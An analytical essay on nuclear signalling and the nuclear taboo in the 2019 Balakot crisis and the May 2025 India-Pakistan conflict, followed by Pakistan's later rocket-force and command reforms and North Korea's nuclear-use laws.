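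In March 2019 the Indian Navy's *Naval Commanders' at Kochi for Operational Discussions* (2019) announced that "nuclear submarines" had moved from an exercise to operational deployment during the crisis. The term covers nuclear-powered submarines, whether or not they carry nuclear weapons. India had two, the *Arihant* and an attack submarine from Russia, the *Chakra*, so the plural implies that both took part. NDTV reported that the *Arihant* had deployed, but the navy would not confirm where it went. It would have had to enter the Arabian Sea to threaten Pakistan with its missiles, which had a range of 750 kilometres. Naval sources who spoke to Business Standard named only the *Chakra*, which they said was protecting an aircraft carrier. Tannenwald writes in her Stimson Center essay that India raised the readiness of its nuclear forces, but her example is a nuclear submarine that she calls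 only "possibly armed". The navy made its announcement about two weeks after the pilot went home, too late to influence decisions in February.

The evidence that India prepared land-based missiles is better. Khan referred to the threat in parliament the next day. India denied preparing the missiles, but Bisaria's later account contradicts his government's denial. Sood writes that on 27 February Pakistan's foreign secretary interrupted a briefing for the American, British and French ambassadors to tell them that India had moved a missile unit closer to the border. But nobody has shown that the missiles had nuclear warheads. Reuters found no suggestion that they did, and Yusuf and Zeb say that Pakistan's leaders did not think India was considering them. Sood identifies the missiles as Prithvis, a family that includes nuclear-capable versions, and notes that by 2019 the shortest-range version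 carried only conventional warheads.

A dual-use missile is still dangerous, because the country under attack may not be able to tell whether the incoming warhead is nuclear or conventional. Lewis, in *Night of Murder*, estimates that one of India's newer short-range missiles would reach Islamabad in less than six minutes. A Pakistani leader would probably not hear of the launch before the missile landed, and commanders would have to guess what had hit them.

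Pakistan's National Command Authority (NCA), which controls its nuclear weapons, is confirmed to have met during the crisis, but the meeting involved no known movement of weapons. On the evening of 26 February the army's spokesman, Major General Asif Ghafoor, announced that Khan had summoned the NCA for the next day. Dawn reported that he added, "I hope you know what the NCA means and what it constitutes." Geo News' *NCA under PM reviews nuclear capability amid rising tensions* (2019) reported that the meeting took place. Unnamed sources told Dunya News that it included a briefing on nuclear capabilities.

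Sood treats Ghafoor's remark as a response to the rising tension after the pilot's capture, but Dawn's report shows that Ghafoor made it the evening before. Pakistan therefore reminded India of its nuclear weapons within a day of the air strike, before using any force itself. The Council on Foreign Relations described the announcement as effectively nuclear sabre-rattling. Yusuf and Zeb call such meetings broad gestures of resolve, though Yusuf later served as Pakistan's national security adviser and has some interest in interpreting them mildly.

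Mike Pompeo, who was US secretary of state during the crisis, writes in his 2023 memoir that India's foreign minister, Sushma Swaraj, told him Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack and India was preparing to escalate in response, according to Dawn's *US ‘prevented’ South Asia nuclear war in 2019, claims Pompeo*. Sood writes that Bajwa told John Bolton, the US national security adviser, that India had moved first to deploy nuclear weapons. Pompeo says American diplomats took a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. But in a passage quoted by The Week, he admits he does not know precisely how close the two countries came to one.

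No public evidence supports either accusation. Swaraj and Bajwa may have believed what they said, since both countries were moving forces and neither trusted the other. They may also have wanted Washington's attention. A catalytic threat normally damages the reputation of the government that makes it. A government that instead reports its enemy's preparations can alarm the Americans just as much while appearing to act responsibly. If either government did this on purpose, it was counting on American horror of nuclear use.

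The Americans took longer to press both sides for restraint than in earlier crises. Bolton had reportedly supported India's right to self-defence before the air strike, and afterwards the Americans urged Pakistan not to retaliate. Pakistan did so without telling them first. The Americans pushed both governments to stop only after the air battle and the missile threats. This partly supports Harry Hannah's warning that foreign governments might become less willing to rescue Pakistan, though the Americans did still intervene.

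### What leaders said about nuclear weapons

On 24 February, two days before the air strike, the former prime minister Manmohan Singh spoke in India at the launch of a book that Sood had edited. He said the most important challenge was to preserve "the nuclear taboo that has prevented its use since 1945". Indian newspapers quoted him widely. He had also praised the norm while in office, so he probably believed in it. But he belonged to the opposition, and Tannenwald found no sign that he influenced Modi's government.

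Modi spoke very differently during the election campaign. At a rally on 18 April he said that the Balakot strike had called "Pakistan's nuclear bluff" and boasted that India had the "mother of nuclear bombs". Three days later he told another crowd that India's nuclear weapons were "not being kept for Diwali", a Hindu festival celebrated with lights and fireworks. Tannenwald takes this to mean that India was not saving the weapons for a special occasion and could use them at any time, but Modi may have meant only that they were not toys.

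In either sense, Modi was answering Pakistani nuclear threats, and at the first rally he had spoken of retaliation. Neither the taboo nor India's pledge of no first use (NFU) forbids a threat to retaliate, so he did not clearly threaten to break the norm. But he did boast and joke about nuclear weapons, which a norm that sets them apart from other weapons should discourage. Tannenwald calls his comments unprecedented for an Indian prime minister.

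Modi's critics in India objected on these grounds. Sushant Singh, an editor at the *Indian Express*, wrote that nobody had used nuclear weapons since 1945 partly because "it is a taboo to suggest their use", and that lowering this barrier would serve India least of all. Shyam Saran, a former head of the foreign service, lamented the threatening tone. The Coalition for Nuclear Disarmament and Peace, which represents 200 Indian groups, condemned Modi's "reckless rhetoric". Their objections are good evidence that some educated Indians believe in the norm and will defend it in public. But none of them could punish Modi, who won the election with a larger majority.

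Pakistan's foreign ministry accused Modi of violating "the norms of being a responsible nuclear state". Ghafoor joined the criticism on 29 April, describing nuclear weapons as a deterrent "that should not be mentioned lightly", and in May he said that "No sane country having this capability would talk about using it." Yet only three months earlier he had invited journalists to consider what a meeting of the NCA meant. Musharraf's similar remark in 2002 had also been a poor guide to his thinking. Ghafoor criticised talk of nuclear use but did not renounce first use. Tannenwald considers his remarks mostly an attempt to make Pakistan look restrained beside Modi. That is a fair judgement, but Ghafoor could hope to gain from the comparison only if he expected his audience to care about the norm.

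Zafar Jaspal, a professor in Islamabad, argued that Pakistan's rulers had avoided escalation because they believe in the nuclear taboo. He defined the taboo as the belief that "an all-out nuclear conflagration is unthinkable". Tannenwald points out that this definition doesn't rule out using tactical nuclear weapons, the ones Pakistan would be most likely to use first.

India's position on first use also became less certain that year. Modi had promised that India would keep its no-first-use pledge under any government, but on 16 August his new defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said its future would depend on circumstances. Singh was an established senior minister who had been home minister during the crisis and was among those Bisaria briefed. The government did not change its official doctrine. But a pledge reassures an enemy only if the enemy expects it to hold in bad circumstances, and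 Pakistanis already doubted India's pledge.

### Room for conventional strikes, or a weaker norm

Many Indians concluded that India could strike Pakistan without starting a nuclear war. The Stimson Center's *Three Years After Balakot* describes a sense in India that Pakistan's "nuclear blackmail strategy has run its course". India had bombed Pakistan outside Kashmir, Pakistan had replied with conventional weapons, and the fighting had stopped within two days. Pakistan's policy of full-spectrum deterrence, meant to deter Indian attacks at every level, had failed to deter this one.

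But Modi overstated the case when he said India had called Pakistan's bluff. A single air raid fell far short of the thresholds for nuclear use that General Khalid Kidwai had listed in 2002.

The raid also did very little damage, which made it easier for Pakistan to stay calm. According to participants who spoke to Dawn, Bajwa learned during the night that the bombs had missed and suggested waiting to meet Khan in the morning. If India had killed 350 people in a seminary, he would have had less freedom to wait, and Hayat's proposal for war might have found more support. Pakistan says it deliberately missed its own targets when it struck back. The crisis is therefore reasonable evidence that nuclear-armed states can carry out conventional strikes that do little harm without starting a nuclear war, but much weaker evidence about strikes that succeed.

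Lewis warns against trusting a safe outcome too much. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, learned only in 1992 that Soviet nuclear weapons were already in Cuba when he and his colleagues were considering an invasion. Modi and Khan may have been just as wrong about where the danger lay.

Pakistan's army took a different lesson from the crisis. In a February 2020 speech, Kidwai described a policy of "quid pro quo plus", under which Pakistan would answer an Indian conventional strike with a slightly stronger one. He said Pakistan had restored stability and that "no new normal was allowed to prevail". Sood finds this self-congratulatory and thinks Kidwai ignores the pressure on Indian leaders to respond to attacks.

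The policy may deter a first strike, but it provides no stopping point if India follows the same rule. If each side replied with a quarter more force than it received, the tenth reply would be more than nine times as large as the original attack. A war could then approach Kidwai's nuclear thresholds through modest-looking steps, without either government deciding to go that far.

Tannenwald thinks the crisis weakened the norm, especially in India. She points to Modi's speeches, the defence minister's remark and India's greater willingness to risk escalation, and says the lack of foreign criticism encouraged India's leaders. The air strike is weak evidence because it was conventional and so did not violate the taboo. The speeches are better evidence because they show a prime minister treating nuclear weapons as an election theme. The defence minister's remark is better still, since it was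 directly about first use.

These findings are compatible with the Indian claim that there was room for conventional strikes, because that claim is about how much force Pakistan would tolerate, while Tannenwald's is about how leaders regard nuclear weapons. If Indian leaders act on the Indian claim by striking harder each time, they will rely more heavily on whatever restrains Pakistan from using nuclear weapons, whether that is the norm or fear.

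Yusuf and Zeb offer some contrary evidence from Pakistan. They find that provocative talk of nuclear weapons has declined with each crisis since 1998, and suggest that both sides have grown more confident in deterrence. They also say that in 2019 Pakistan worried that raising nuclear risks would alienate Washington and the rest of the world. A norm that works through reputation would have this effect. But the norm would have restrained what Pakistan said, and the crisis never gave Pakistan a serious reason to use the weapons.

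Tannenwald suggests that Balakot may have moved India further from the taboo and Pakistan closer to it. The first claim plausibly describes what Indian leaders said, although India kept its pledge. She bases the second on Ghafoor's statements and on a March 2019 poll in which most Pakistanis opposed using nuclear weapons first. But neither Ghafoor nor the public decides whether Pakistan uses them, and the army kept its option of first use.

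## The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan

India's bombs apparently missed at Balakot in 2019, so that crisis showed little about how Pakistan would respond to damaging strikes. In May 2025 Indian missiles hit air bases across Pakistan, including one close to the capital. Pakistan fired ballistic missiles at Indian bases, and later the same day the two governments agreed to stop fighting. Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, call the four days of fighting the worst between the two countries since the Kargil war. President Donald Trump says he stopped the conflict from becoming a nuclear war, while Pakistan's former national security adviser found hardly any nuclear signalling in it.

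### From Pahalgam to the first strikes

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in a meadow popular with tourists near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Witnesses said the gunmen had picked out Hindu men. A little-known group called the Resistance Front claimed the attack and then withdrew the claim. India regards the group as a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba, which carried out the 2008 Mumbai attacks. Pakistan denied any part in the killings, suggested that India had staged them, and offered to join a neutral investigation, which India refused. Christopher Clary, in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), notes that India released little evidence tying Pakistan to the group. Most foreign governments accepted India's accusation anyway, because Pakistan had supported militants for so long.

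On 23 April India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which gives Pakistan the three western rivers of the Indus basin and India the three eastern ones. The treaty had survived every earlier crisis. India would hold it "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up supporting cross-border terrorism, according to a statement that the Permanent Court of Arbitration later quoted. The next day Pakistan closed its airspace to Indian airlines, stopped all trade with India, and warned that it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war.

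Washington showed little interest at first. Trump told reporters on 25 April that the two countries would "get it figured out one way or the other". Moeed Yusuf and Rizwan Zeb suggest in the Nautilus Institute study that India could have taken this as a sign that the United States would not stand in its way. On 29 April Prime Minister Narendra Modi gave his armed forces "complete operational freedom" to choose their targets and timing.

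Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites it linked to militants, five in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four in Punjab. Two of the Punjab targets, at Muridke and Bahawalpur, had long been associated with Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed. India had not struck so deep in Punjab, Pakistan's most important province, since the 1971 war. It used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time but avoided military targets. The attack took 25 minutes, according to Sood, and India then told Pakistan's military that the operation was over unless Pakistan escalated.

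Pakistani fighters and air defences responded within hours and appear to have brought down several Indian aircraft. Clary thinks India's restraint may have contributed to the losses. India could have protected its aircraft by first attacking Pakistan's air defences, but that would have killed soldiers and undermined its claim to be hitting only terrorists. An Indian planner could reasonably conclude that the next attack should begin with the air defences, which would start the next conflict at a more dangerous level.

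Clary and Sood think the fighting could have ended that day, with India claiming to have punished militants and Pakistan claiming a victory in the air. But Pakistan's leaders apparently decided that shooting down aircraft was not enough to deter another attack.

### Drones, missiles and air bases

India says that Pakistan sent drones and missiles against 15 places on the night of 7–8 May. Pakistan denied it. The next morning India attacked air-defence radars in Pakistan, including one in Lahore, and described this as a reply "in the same domain, with the same intensity". The Pakistani public had not heard of any Pakistani attack that would explain a reply, so they saw the Indian strikes as new aggression. Both sides sent more drones the following night. Meanwhile, their armies shelled each other along the Line of Control (LoC), killing more than 50 people. The shelling may have caused most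 of the conflict's deaths, which Clary puts at fewer than 200 in all.

The largest attacks came on the night of 9–10 May. India struck at least 11 military sites, including the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, where the explosions woke people in neighbouring Islamabad. Pakistan used larger drones and fired Fatah-I and Fatah-II missiles, the first conventional ballistic missiles it had used against India.

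Each side says the other escalated first that night. Sood describes the Indian strikes as retaliation for Pakistani attacks. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters, in a report that BusinessWorld republished, that the attack on Nur Khan "left us with no option but to retaliate". Clary thinks events were so confused that neither side could have been sure whose turn it was to respond. Such confusion is a serious problem for any theory of limited war in which each government carefully matches the other's last strike.

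The two governments also disagree about most of the losses:

| Claim | Who makes it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Six Indian fighters shot down on 7 May | Pakistan | Crash sites or videos support up to four |
| Pakistani aircraft destroyed | India | Missiles hit large hangars, but no clear evidence shows aircraft inside |
| More than 100 terrorists killed on 7 May | India | Unlikely, because Pakistan had been emptying such sites |
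| 40 civilians killed on 7 May | Pakistan | India acknowledges no civilian deaths |
| Damage at 11 Pakistani military sites | India | Satellite images confirm most of the air bases, but not the three radar sites |
| Major damage at 15 Indian air bases | Pakistan | Images show no clear damage; India admits limited damage at four |

The first claim is partly settled. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* lists a Rafale, a Mirage, a MiG-29 and a Sukhoi-30 as shot down. India's chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, acknowledged at the end of May that India had lost aircraft, but he rejected Pakistan's figure of six without giving his own.

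On the last night India did far more damage than Pakistan did, though not enough to disable the bases it hit. This makes 2025 better evidence than Balakot that a nuclear-armed state can absorb a damaging conventional attack without using nuclear weapons. But the damage was well short of the thresholds that General Khalid Kidwai had described in 2002. India took no territory, its aircraft stayed on its own side of the border, and its ground forces did not fight outside Kashmir. Pakistan's leaders again had no strong reason to use nuclear weapons, so their restraint is weak evidence about whether a norm would hold them back.

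### How the fighting stopped

On 8 May the American vice president, J. D. Vance, said he hoped the fighting would not become "God forbid, a nuclear conflict", but he also called it "fundamentally none of our business". A day later he spoke to Modi by telephone. Administration officials told CNN that "alarming intelligence" had changed their minds. Clary's reconstruction of the order of events over the next 20 hours rules out some popular explanations of what alarmed them.

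| Pakistan time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 May, about 9 p.m. | Vance warns Modi of a high probability of "dramatic escalation" |
| 10 May, about 2.30 a.m. | India strikes Nur Khan |
| 7.30 a.m. | Reuters reports that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif has called a meeting of the National Command Authority (NCA) |
| About 8 a.m. | The US State Department announces that Secretary of State Marco Rubio has spoken to Pakistan's army chief, General Asim Munir |
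| 8.45 a.m. | Pakistan's director of military operations rings his Indian counterpart, who does not answer |
| 10.30 a.m. | Pakistan's defence minister says that no NCA meeting is scheduled |
| 12.45 p.m. | The two directors of military operations speak |
| 3 p.m. | They agree a ceasefire, to start at 4.30 p.m. |
| 4.55 p.m. | Trump announces it |

*The New York Times* reported that the strike on Nur Khan had raised American fears of nuclear war, and Sood partly attributes Washington's change of mind to reports of the NCA meeting. The strike and the meeting probably both added to the alarm, but Vance had called Modi hours before either.

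Clary suggests two other possibilities. American intelligence may have seen Pakistan preparing its short-range ballistic missiles, although he doubts that conventional missiles alone would have caused such alarm. Or it may have detected a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. He has no direct evidence for either.

*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) reports a third explanation, offered by *The Wall Street Journal*, that American intelligence suggested India had launched a BrahMos cruise missile at Pakistan. This alone is hard to accept as the cause, because debris that Pakistan reportedly recovered suggests India had already used the BrahMos on 7 May.

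India says it agreed the ceasefire directly with Pakistan, at Pakistan's request and without mediation. Pakistan thanked the United States for mediating. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Rubio apparently persuaded Munir to seek a ceasefire and told India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar. According to an Indian journalist close to Modi's government, Jaishankar replied that any proposal had to come through the military hotline, and officers from the two countries then agreed the ceasefire over it. Rubio had also offered Pakistan American help in starting talks with India. He later announced that the two countries would meet at a neutral site, but India denied agreeing to this. India also denied Trump's claim that he had used trade to persuade both sides to stop fighting.

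Rubio therefore played a substantial part in the ceasefire, but both governments also wanted to stop fighting. India had shown that it could hit Pakistani bases and saw little to gain from more strikes, and Pakistan could tell its public that it had hit back.

The American change of mind also bears on whether Washington was responding to a nuclear norm. In 2002 the United States had a strong reason to prevent even a conventional war, because it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. It had no such reason in 2025, and at first it stayed out while two nuclear-armed states bombed each other. If it then intervened because it feared nuclear use, the special status of nuclear weapons mattered more to its response than in 2002. But nobody outside the government knows what the intelligence showed, and American leaders could have acted from fear of mass death without caring about the tradition of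 non-use.

### Threats over water and a meeting that never happened

Pakistan's clearest written hint at nuclear weapons came in a statement about river water, published by the Press Information Department (2025) on 24 April. In it, the National Security Committee promised to answer any diversion of the country's river water "with full force across the complete spectrum of National Power". The Wire's *Pahalgam Attack* called this a pointed reference to possible nuclear use. The wording resembles "full-spectrum deterrence", the name of Pakistan's nuclear policy, and Kidwai's economic threshold for nuclear use had already covered water.

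Yusuf and Zeb quote the same sentence but mistakenly attribute it to the committee's meeting of 7 May, after the first Indian strikes. In its statement of 7 May, also from Pakistan's Press Information Department (2025), the committee invoked the right of self-defence under the United Nations Charter and authorised the armed forces to take "corresponding actions", but did not repeat the phrase.

Pakistan hinted at nuclear weapons two weeks before any missile had landed, to deter India from interfering with its rivers. Once India attacked, the committee used more restrained language. It may have thought that a nuclear hint would lose Pakistan the foreign sympathy it could gain by presenting itself as the victim, which would fit a norm that works through reputation. It may also have seen no need for a nuclear hint, since Pakistan was about to respond with conventional weapons.

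Even the April statement was vague. "National power" includes diplomacy and conventional force, and Pakistan reserved the phrase for an attempt to stop or divert water, not the suspension of the treaty. If the phrase was a nuclear hint, Pakistan was again suggesting, as in 2002, that it might use nuclear weapons first in response to something other than a military attack.

On 7 May, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accused India of bringing "the two nuclear-armed states closer to a major conflict" (*Pakistan Strongly Condemns India's Blatant Aggression*, 2025). The ministry did not threaten anyone, but foreign governments were bound to notice the word "nuclear-armed".

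Clary considers the reported NCA meeting the most overt nuclear signal of the conflict. The military told Reuters that Sharif had called the meeting, and three hours later the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said no meeting was scheduled. Yusuf and Zeb write that Sharif cancelled it. Asif's words could describe a cancelled meeting or one that nobody had arranged, and the public record does not show which is correct.

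The announcement of the NCA meeting looks like a catalytic threat. Clary thinks it may have prompted the call between Rubio and Munir. But the Americans had been seriously worried since the previous evening, and the call may have come before the announcement. Pakistan's leaders may have dropped the meeting simply because they were already negotiating a ceasefire and wanted more time. In 2019, by contrast, the NCA met as announced.

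### Nur Khan and the Kirana Hills

India's strike on the Nur Khan air base worried many observers because the base shares a military cantonment, Chaklala, with Pakistan's nuclear planners in the Strategic Plans Division. The division's offices are more than a kilometre from the base. An Indian air marshal, A. K. Bharti, drew attention to the location when he said "Mind you: Chaklala is Islamabad" at a press conference.

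One former Indian officer told McClafferty that the strike showed Pakistan that India could reach anywhere in the country. Other former officers insisted that India did not mean to threaten nuclear facilities. Both can be true, but Pakistani commanders could not know how far the attack would go. They might have feared that India was trying to destroy their nuclear command before it could order retaliation. Indian media later reported intercepted messages that suggested this fear. Clary told Reuters that Pakistan may have seen the attack as more dangerous than India intended.

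According to a more dramatic rumour, India had bombed a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, near the Sargodha air base. Clary traces the rumour to false reports of radiation leaks and to unclear videos, at least one from another conflict. Bharti denied that India had hit the hills, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said in mid-May that it knew of no radiation leak at any Pakistani nuclear facility. India did strike the Sargodha base, which may have made the rumour easier to believe. India had a reason to deny attacking a storage site, but Pakistan did not accuse it of doing so, even though it publicised the other strikes as aggression. No satellite image has shown damage to a storage site.

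In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and several of McClafferty's interviewees said that this agreement held throughout the conflict. However, it protects declared facilities but not air bases, where aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons may be parked beside ordinary ones.

The nuclear taboo has the same gap, because destroying a nuclear warhead with a conventional missile is not a first use of nuclear weapons. India could respect both the 1988 agreement and its own no-first-use (NFU) pledge and still give Pakistan reason to fear losing its arsenal. That fear might lead Pakistan to break the taboo in response to a conventional attack.

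### A nuclear war averted, or hardly a nuclear crisis

Yusuf and Zeb conclude that "No nuclear signalling of note took place during the crisis." Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, and the conclusion supports Pakistan's view of itself as a responsible nuclear power. But Sood, a former Indian diplomat with no motive to flatter Pakistan, largely agrees. He finds no nuclear threats by either side except in the NCA episode.

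Their agreement is fairly strong evidence about what the two governments did in public, but much weaker evidence about what they did in private. If American intelligence saw Pakistan moving nuclear weapons on 8 or 9 May, Pakistan signalled to Washington without issuing a statement. Yusuf and Zeb rely on public evidence, but satellites and intercepted messages would probably reveal the first preparations to the Americans long before anyone else knew of them.

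Trump went much further, saying after the ceasefire that "We stopped a nuclear conflict" and in his 2026 State of the Union address that without American efforts it "would have been a nuclear war". *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026) grants that he "had a point", because the fighting was the most serious between two nuclear powers in decades.

The fighting was serious, but that does not show that nuclear war was coming. To support his claim about what would have happened without a ceasefire, Trump would need evidence that at least one government was prepared to use nuclear weapons, and he has not published any. A better argument for the American intervention is that further conventional attacks could have moved closer to Pakistan's nuclear thresholds. On the morning of 10 May, Pakistani officers reportedly feared an attack on the port of Karachi, whose closure might have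 looked like the economic strangulation that Kidwai had listed as a ground for nuclear use.

Clary is more careful than Trump and less reassuring than Yusuf and Zeb. He finds less overt nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises, but he thinks nuclear weapons "heavily conditioned" how both sides acted. India kept its army out of Pakistan, and both governments announced limits on their military action. Governments may act this way because they fear nuclear war, even if they don't mention it.

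McClafferty's report for the British American Security Information Council (BASIC) offers some evidence of what people in both countries believed. It draws on 30 interviews with experts, former diplomats and former military officers. McClafferty concludes that both sides saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first and thought they could control escalation, and that this confidence led them to take greater risks with conventional forces.

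The interviews also revealed a disagreement over whether there is room for conventional war below Pakistan's nuclear threshold. India regards its strikes as proof that there is. Pakistani experts reject this, because their country's nuclear policy is meant to make India fear that any large conventional attack could turn nuclear. They believe that Pakistan's reply closed any room the strikes had opened. One interviewee called this mismatch "one of the most alarming elements" of the crisis.

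None of the interviewees had to make decisions in May 2025, and people are likely to remember a crisis that ended safely as more controllable than it felt. Their reasons are still informative. A former Indian officer relied on deterrence when he explained why he was confident that the strike on Nur Khan would not lead to nuclear war: "if you go nuclear it is going to affect both sides equally badly". Neither he nor the Indian officials whom Paul Kapur interviewed in 2004 suggested that Pakistani commanders would think nuclear use wrong.

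### What Modi meant by nuclear blackmail

In an address on 12 May, Modi said that India had only paused its operation, and he set out a policy for responding to future terrorist attacks. India would answer any such attack on its own terms, would not distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them, and would "not tolerate nuclear blackmail". He also called terrorism an act of war. His defence minister said that the crisis "is not over yet".

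Modi used the phrase "nuclear blackmail" to mean the protection that Pakistan's nuclear weapons seem to give militants on its soil, and he promised that India would strike the militants anyway. If India holds back from striking a training camp because Pakistan might use nuclear weapons, the threat has worked without anyone stating it.

Modi's speech was compatible with India's NFU pledge, which covers only India's own use of nuclear weapons, and it contained no nuclear threat. McClafferty finds that because India does not intend to use nuclear weapons first, Indians feel it is free to respond with conventional ones. The speech was also more measured than Modi's remarks at election rallies in 2019. The word "blackmail" implies that nuclear coercion is illegitimate, an idea close to the nuclear taboo, but Modi used the word to justify taking Pakistan's warnings less seriously.

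Pakistan did not accept the new policy. Its foreign ministry said on 16 May that its counterstrikes had "reinforced the credibility of its deterrence", and that the only acceptable norm was respect for sovereignty. Both governments had told their people that they had won. Pervaiz (2026), in *One Year After Pahalgam*, compares these narratives because they could affect the next crisis. India has a reason to strike harder again if it believes that doing so made Pakistan give in, and Pakistan has a reason to reply faster if it believes that its reply made India stop.

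Both beliefs depend on trust that neither country will use nuclear weapons. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* describes both countries as believing that their crises will not escalate to the nuclear level. The record since 1998 supports that belief, but only for the kinds of attack that have already happened.

If India thinks Pakistan's nuclear threshold is equally likely to lie at any of ten increasing levels of conventional attack, the first level carries a 1-in-10 risk of crossing it. If India carries out the first four without crossing it, the threshold must lie at one of the remaining six, so the fifth carries a 1-in-6 risk. In this example, India can safely repeat an earlier attack, but the next level up is riskier than the first was.

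The assumption of ten equally likely levels is invented. India could also have learned from 2025 that Pakistan is more cautious in general than it had feared, and four days of fighting cannot show which lesson is right. The threshold is also unlikely to stay fixed, because it depends on who governs Pakistan and how frightened they are.

Successful strikes also raise the level at which the next crisis begins. One of McClafferty's interviewees said it "will not start from zero" but from where the two sides stopped on 10 May. Sood warns that India's next attack may not be limited to terrorist targets, because Modi's refusal to distinguish terrorists from their sponsors is a warning to Pakistan's military. In 2025 India struck militant sites first and hit air bases only on the final night.

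If India ignores ordinary warnings, Pakistan may feel it needs stronger ones. It could announce an NCA meeting and then hold it, or move warheads where Indian and American satellites would detect them. Yusuf and Zeb find that nuclear talk has declined since 1998, but expect that it may grow again if India's advantage widens or Pakistan can no longer rely on American mediation. The quiet of May 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to the next crisis, even if it came partly from respect for the norm.

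### Pakistan's rocket force and new command

On 13 August 2025 Sharif announced the Army Rocket Force Command. Dawn's *New ‘rocket force’ to bolster strike capability* said its purpose was to strike deep inside India "without reaching for the nuclear trigger". On 30 September the army announced a test launch of the force's new Fatah-IV cruise missile to a range of 750 kilometres, according to the defence publisher Janes. The force launched a Fatah-II in training in April 2026, Mandal reported in *Pakistan conducts training launch of Fatah-II missile*, also for Janes.

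Pakistan's generals evidently saw a weakness in their position. Full-spectrum deterrence had not stopped India from attacking air bases across Pakistan, and the short-range Nasr missile was no use against those attacks because India had sent no troops for it to hit. *Pakistan Army Rocket Force Command Signals* (2026), published by the Indian military think tank CLAWS, quotes an official of Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division as saying that "if force is employed, deterrence by definition has failed". CLAWS reads this as an admission that Pakistan had to change its strategy. That reading suits India, but Pakistan's creation of a new rocket force is hard to reconcile with its public claim that deterrence worked.

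The force could make nuclear use less likely, because a government that can hit back with conventional missiles has less need to choose between accepting defeat and using a nuclear weapon. The new command also separates conventional missiles from nuclear ones, and The Diplomat (2025) reports that it will have its headquarters away from the nuclear command centres for that reason. A working norm should produce this kind of clear separation. According to The News' *A rocket force*, Pakistan had already kept the two separate in May, when it used no missiles from the commands that handle its nuclear weapons.

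Pakistan also has good practical reasons for the separation. It does not want India to mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one and respond as if it were. India probably could not tell them apart in flight. The Fatah-IV has a similar range to Pakistan's Babur cruise missiles, some of which can carry nuclear warheads, and Indian radar operators would see the missile long before they could learn which headquarters had launched it. More conventional missiles also give Pakistan more ways to answer an Indian attack, so a war could escalate quickly while staying conventional.

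The command of Pakistan's nuclear weapons also changed. In November 2025 Pakistan adopted its 27th constitutional amendment, which rewrote the article on military command (European Union Agency for Asylum, *Pakistan Army*). The amendment made the army chief, Munir, chief of all the defence forces and abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs of staff. It also created a commander of the National Strategic Command, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on Munir's recommendation.

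The reform may reduce confusion in a crisis because foreign governments will know whom to call, and Rubio had already called Munir in May 2025. But it also removes a possible source of disagreement. In 2019 the chairman of the joint chiefs reportedly proposed war, while the army chief proposed a limited air operation. The next army chief might favour war, and the commander of the nuclear forces would owe him his appointment. If a conviction that nuclear use is wrong restrains Pakistan at all, fewer people would now have to abandon it before Pakistan used nuclear weapons.

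## North Korea's law on nuclear use and its record of threats

Kim Jong-un, who has ruled North Korea since 2011, alone may order a nuclear strike. Pakistan's 2025 reform moved its own nuclear command closer to this kind of one-man control. Kim has set out in published laws when he might order a strike. The laws show what he wants other governments to believe, but they do not bind him. Davenport notes in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (2022) that the legislature that passes them is largely symbolic and is unlikely to stop him from changing his policy.

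### The laws of 2013 and 2022

North Korea's Supreme People's Assembly adopted the first of these laws on 1 April 2013, during a crisis with the United States and South Korea. A Xinhua report in China Daily, *DPRK legislates status of defensive nuclear state* (2013), repeated the word "defensive", and much of the law's text fits that description. Cheon (2013) describes its ten articles in *The Kim Jong-un Regime's "Byungjin" (Parallel Development) Policy*. In the first, North Korea says American hostility forced it to arm. The fourth allows nuclear use only on the Supreme Commander's final order, to repel or retaliate against an attack by "any hostile nuclear weapons state".

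Cheon notes that this was never a pledge of no first use, because a conventional American invasion would have met the condition. North Korea's law has therefore always allowed the first use of nuclear weapons, which the nuclear taboo forbids, though another country had to attack first.

The Assembly replaced that law on 8 September 2022. Ellen Kim, in CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary from a Washington research centre, summarises five conditions under which North Korea may now use nuclear weapons:

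- An enemy has attacked with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, or is about to.
- An enemy has struck the leadership or the nuclear command, with any kind of weapon, or is about to.
- An enemy has launched a lethal attack on important strategic targets, or is about to.
- Nuclear use is unavoidable for stopping a war from expanding and seizing the initiative in it.
- A catastrophic crisis threatens the existence of the state and the safety of its people.

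The first three conditions allow North Korea to use nuclear weapons before anyone has attacked it. The third, in the official translation that Davenport quotes, covers an attack "judged to be on the horizon". Kim makes that judgment, and the law sets no standard of evidence. American and South Korean forces regularly hold large exercises near the border and have rehearsed killing or capturing the North Korean leadership, and Pyongyang could find it hard to tell such a rehearsal from the start of a real attack.

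| | 2013 law | 2022 law |
|---|---|---|
| Why North Korea has the weapons | American hostility forced it to arm | No explanation |
| Conventional attack | Allows nuclear use if the attacker is a hostile nuclear state | Allows it after a strike on the leadership or on strategic targets, even by a state without nuclear weapons |
| Attack that has not begun | No provision | Allows nuclear use if North Korea judges the attack imminent |
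| Course of a war | No provision | Allows nuclear use to seize the initiative |
| Danger to the command system | No provision | Orders an automatic nuclear strike |
| States without nuclear weapons | Conditional promise not to attack or threaten them | Similar promise |
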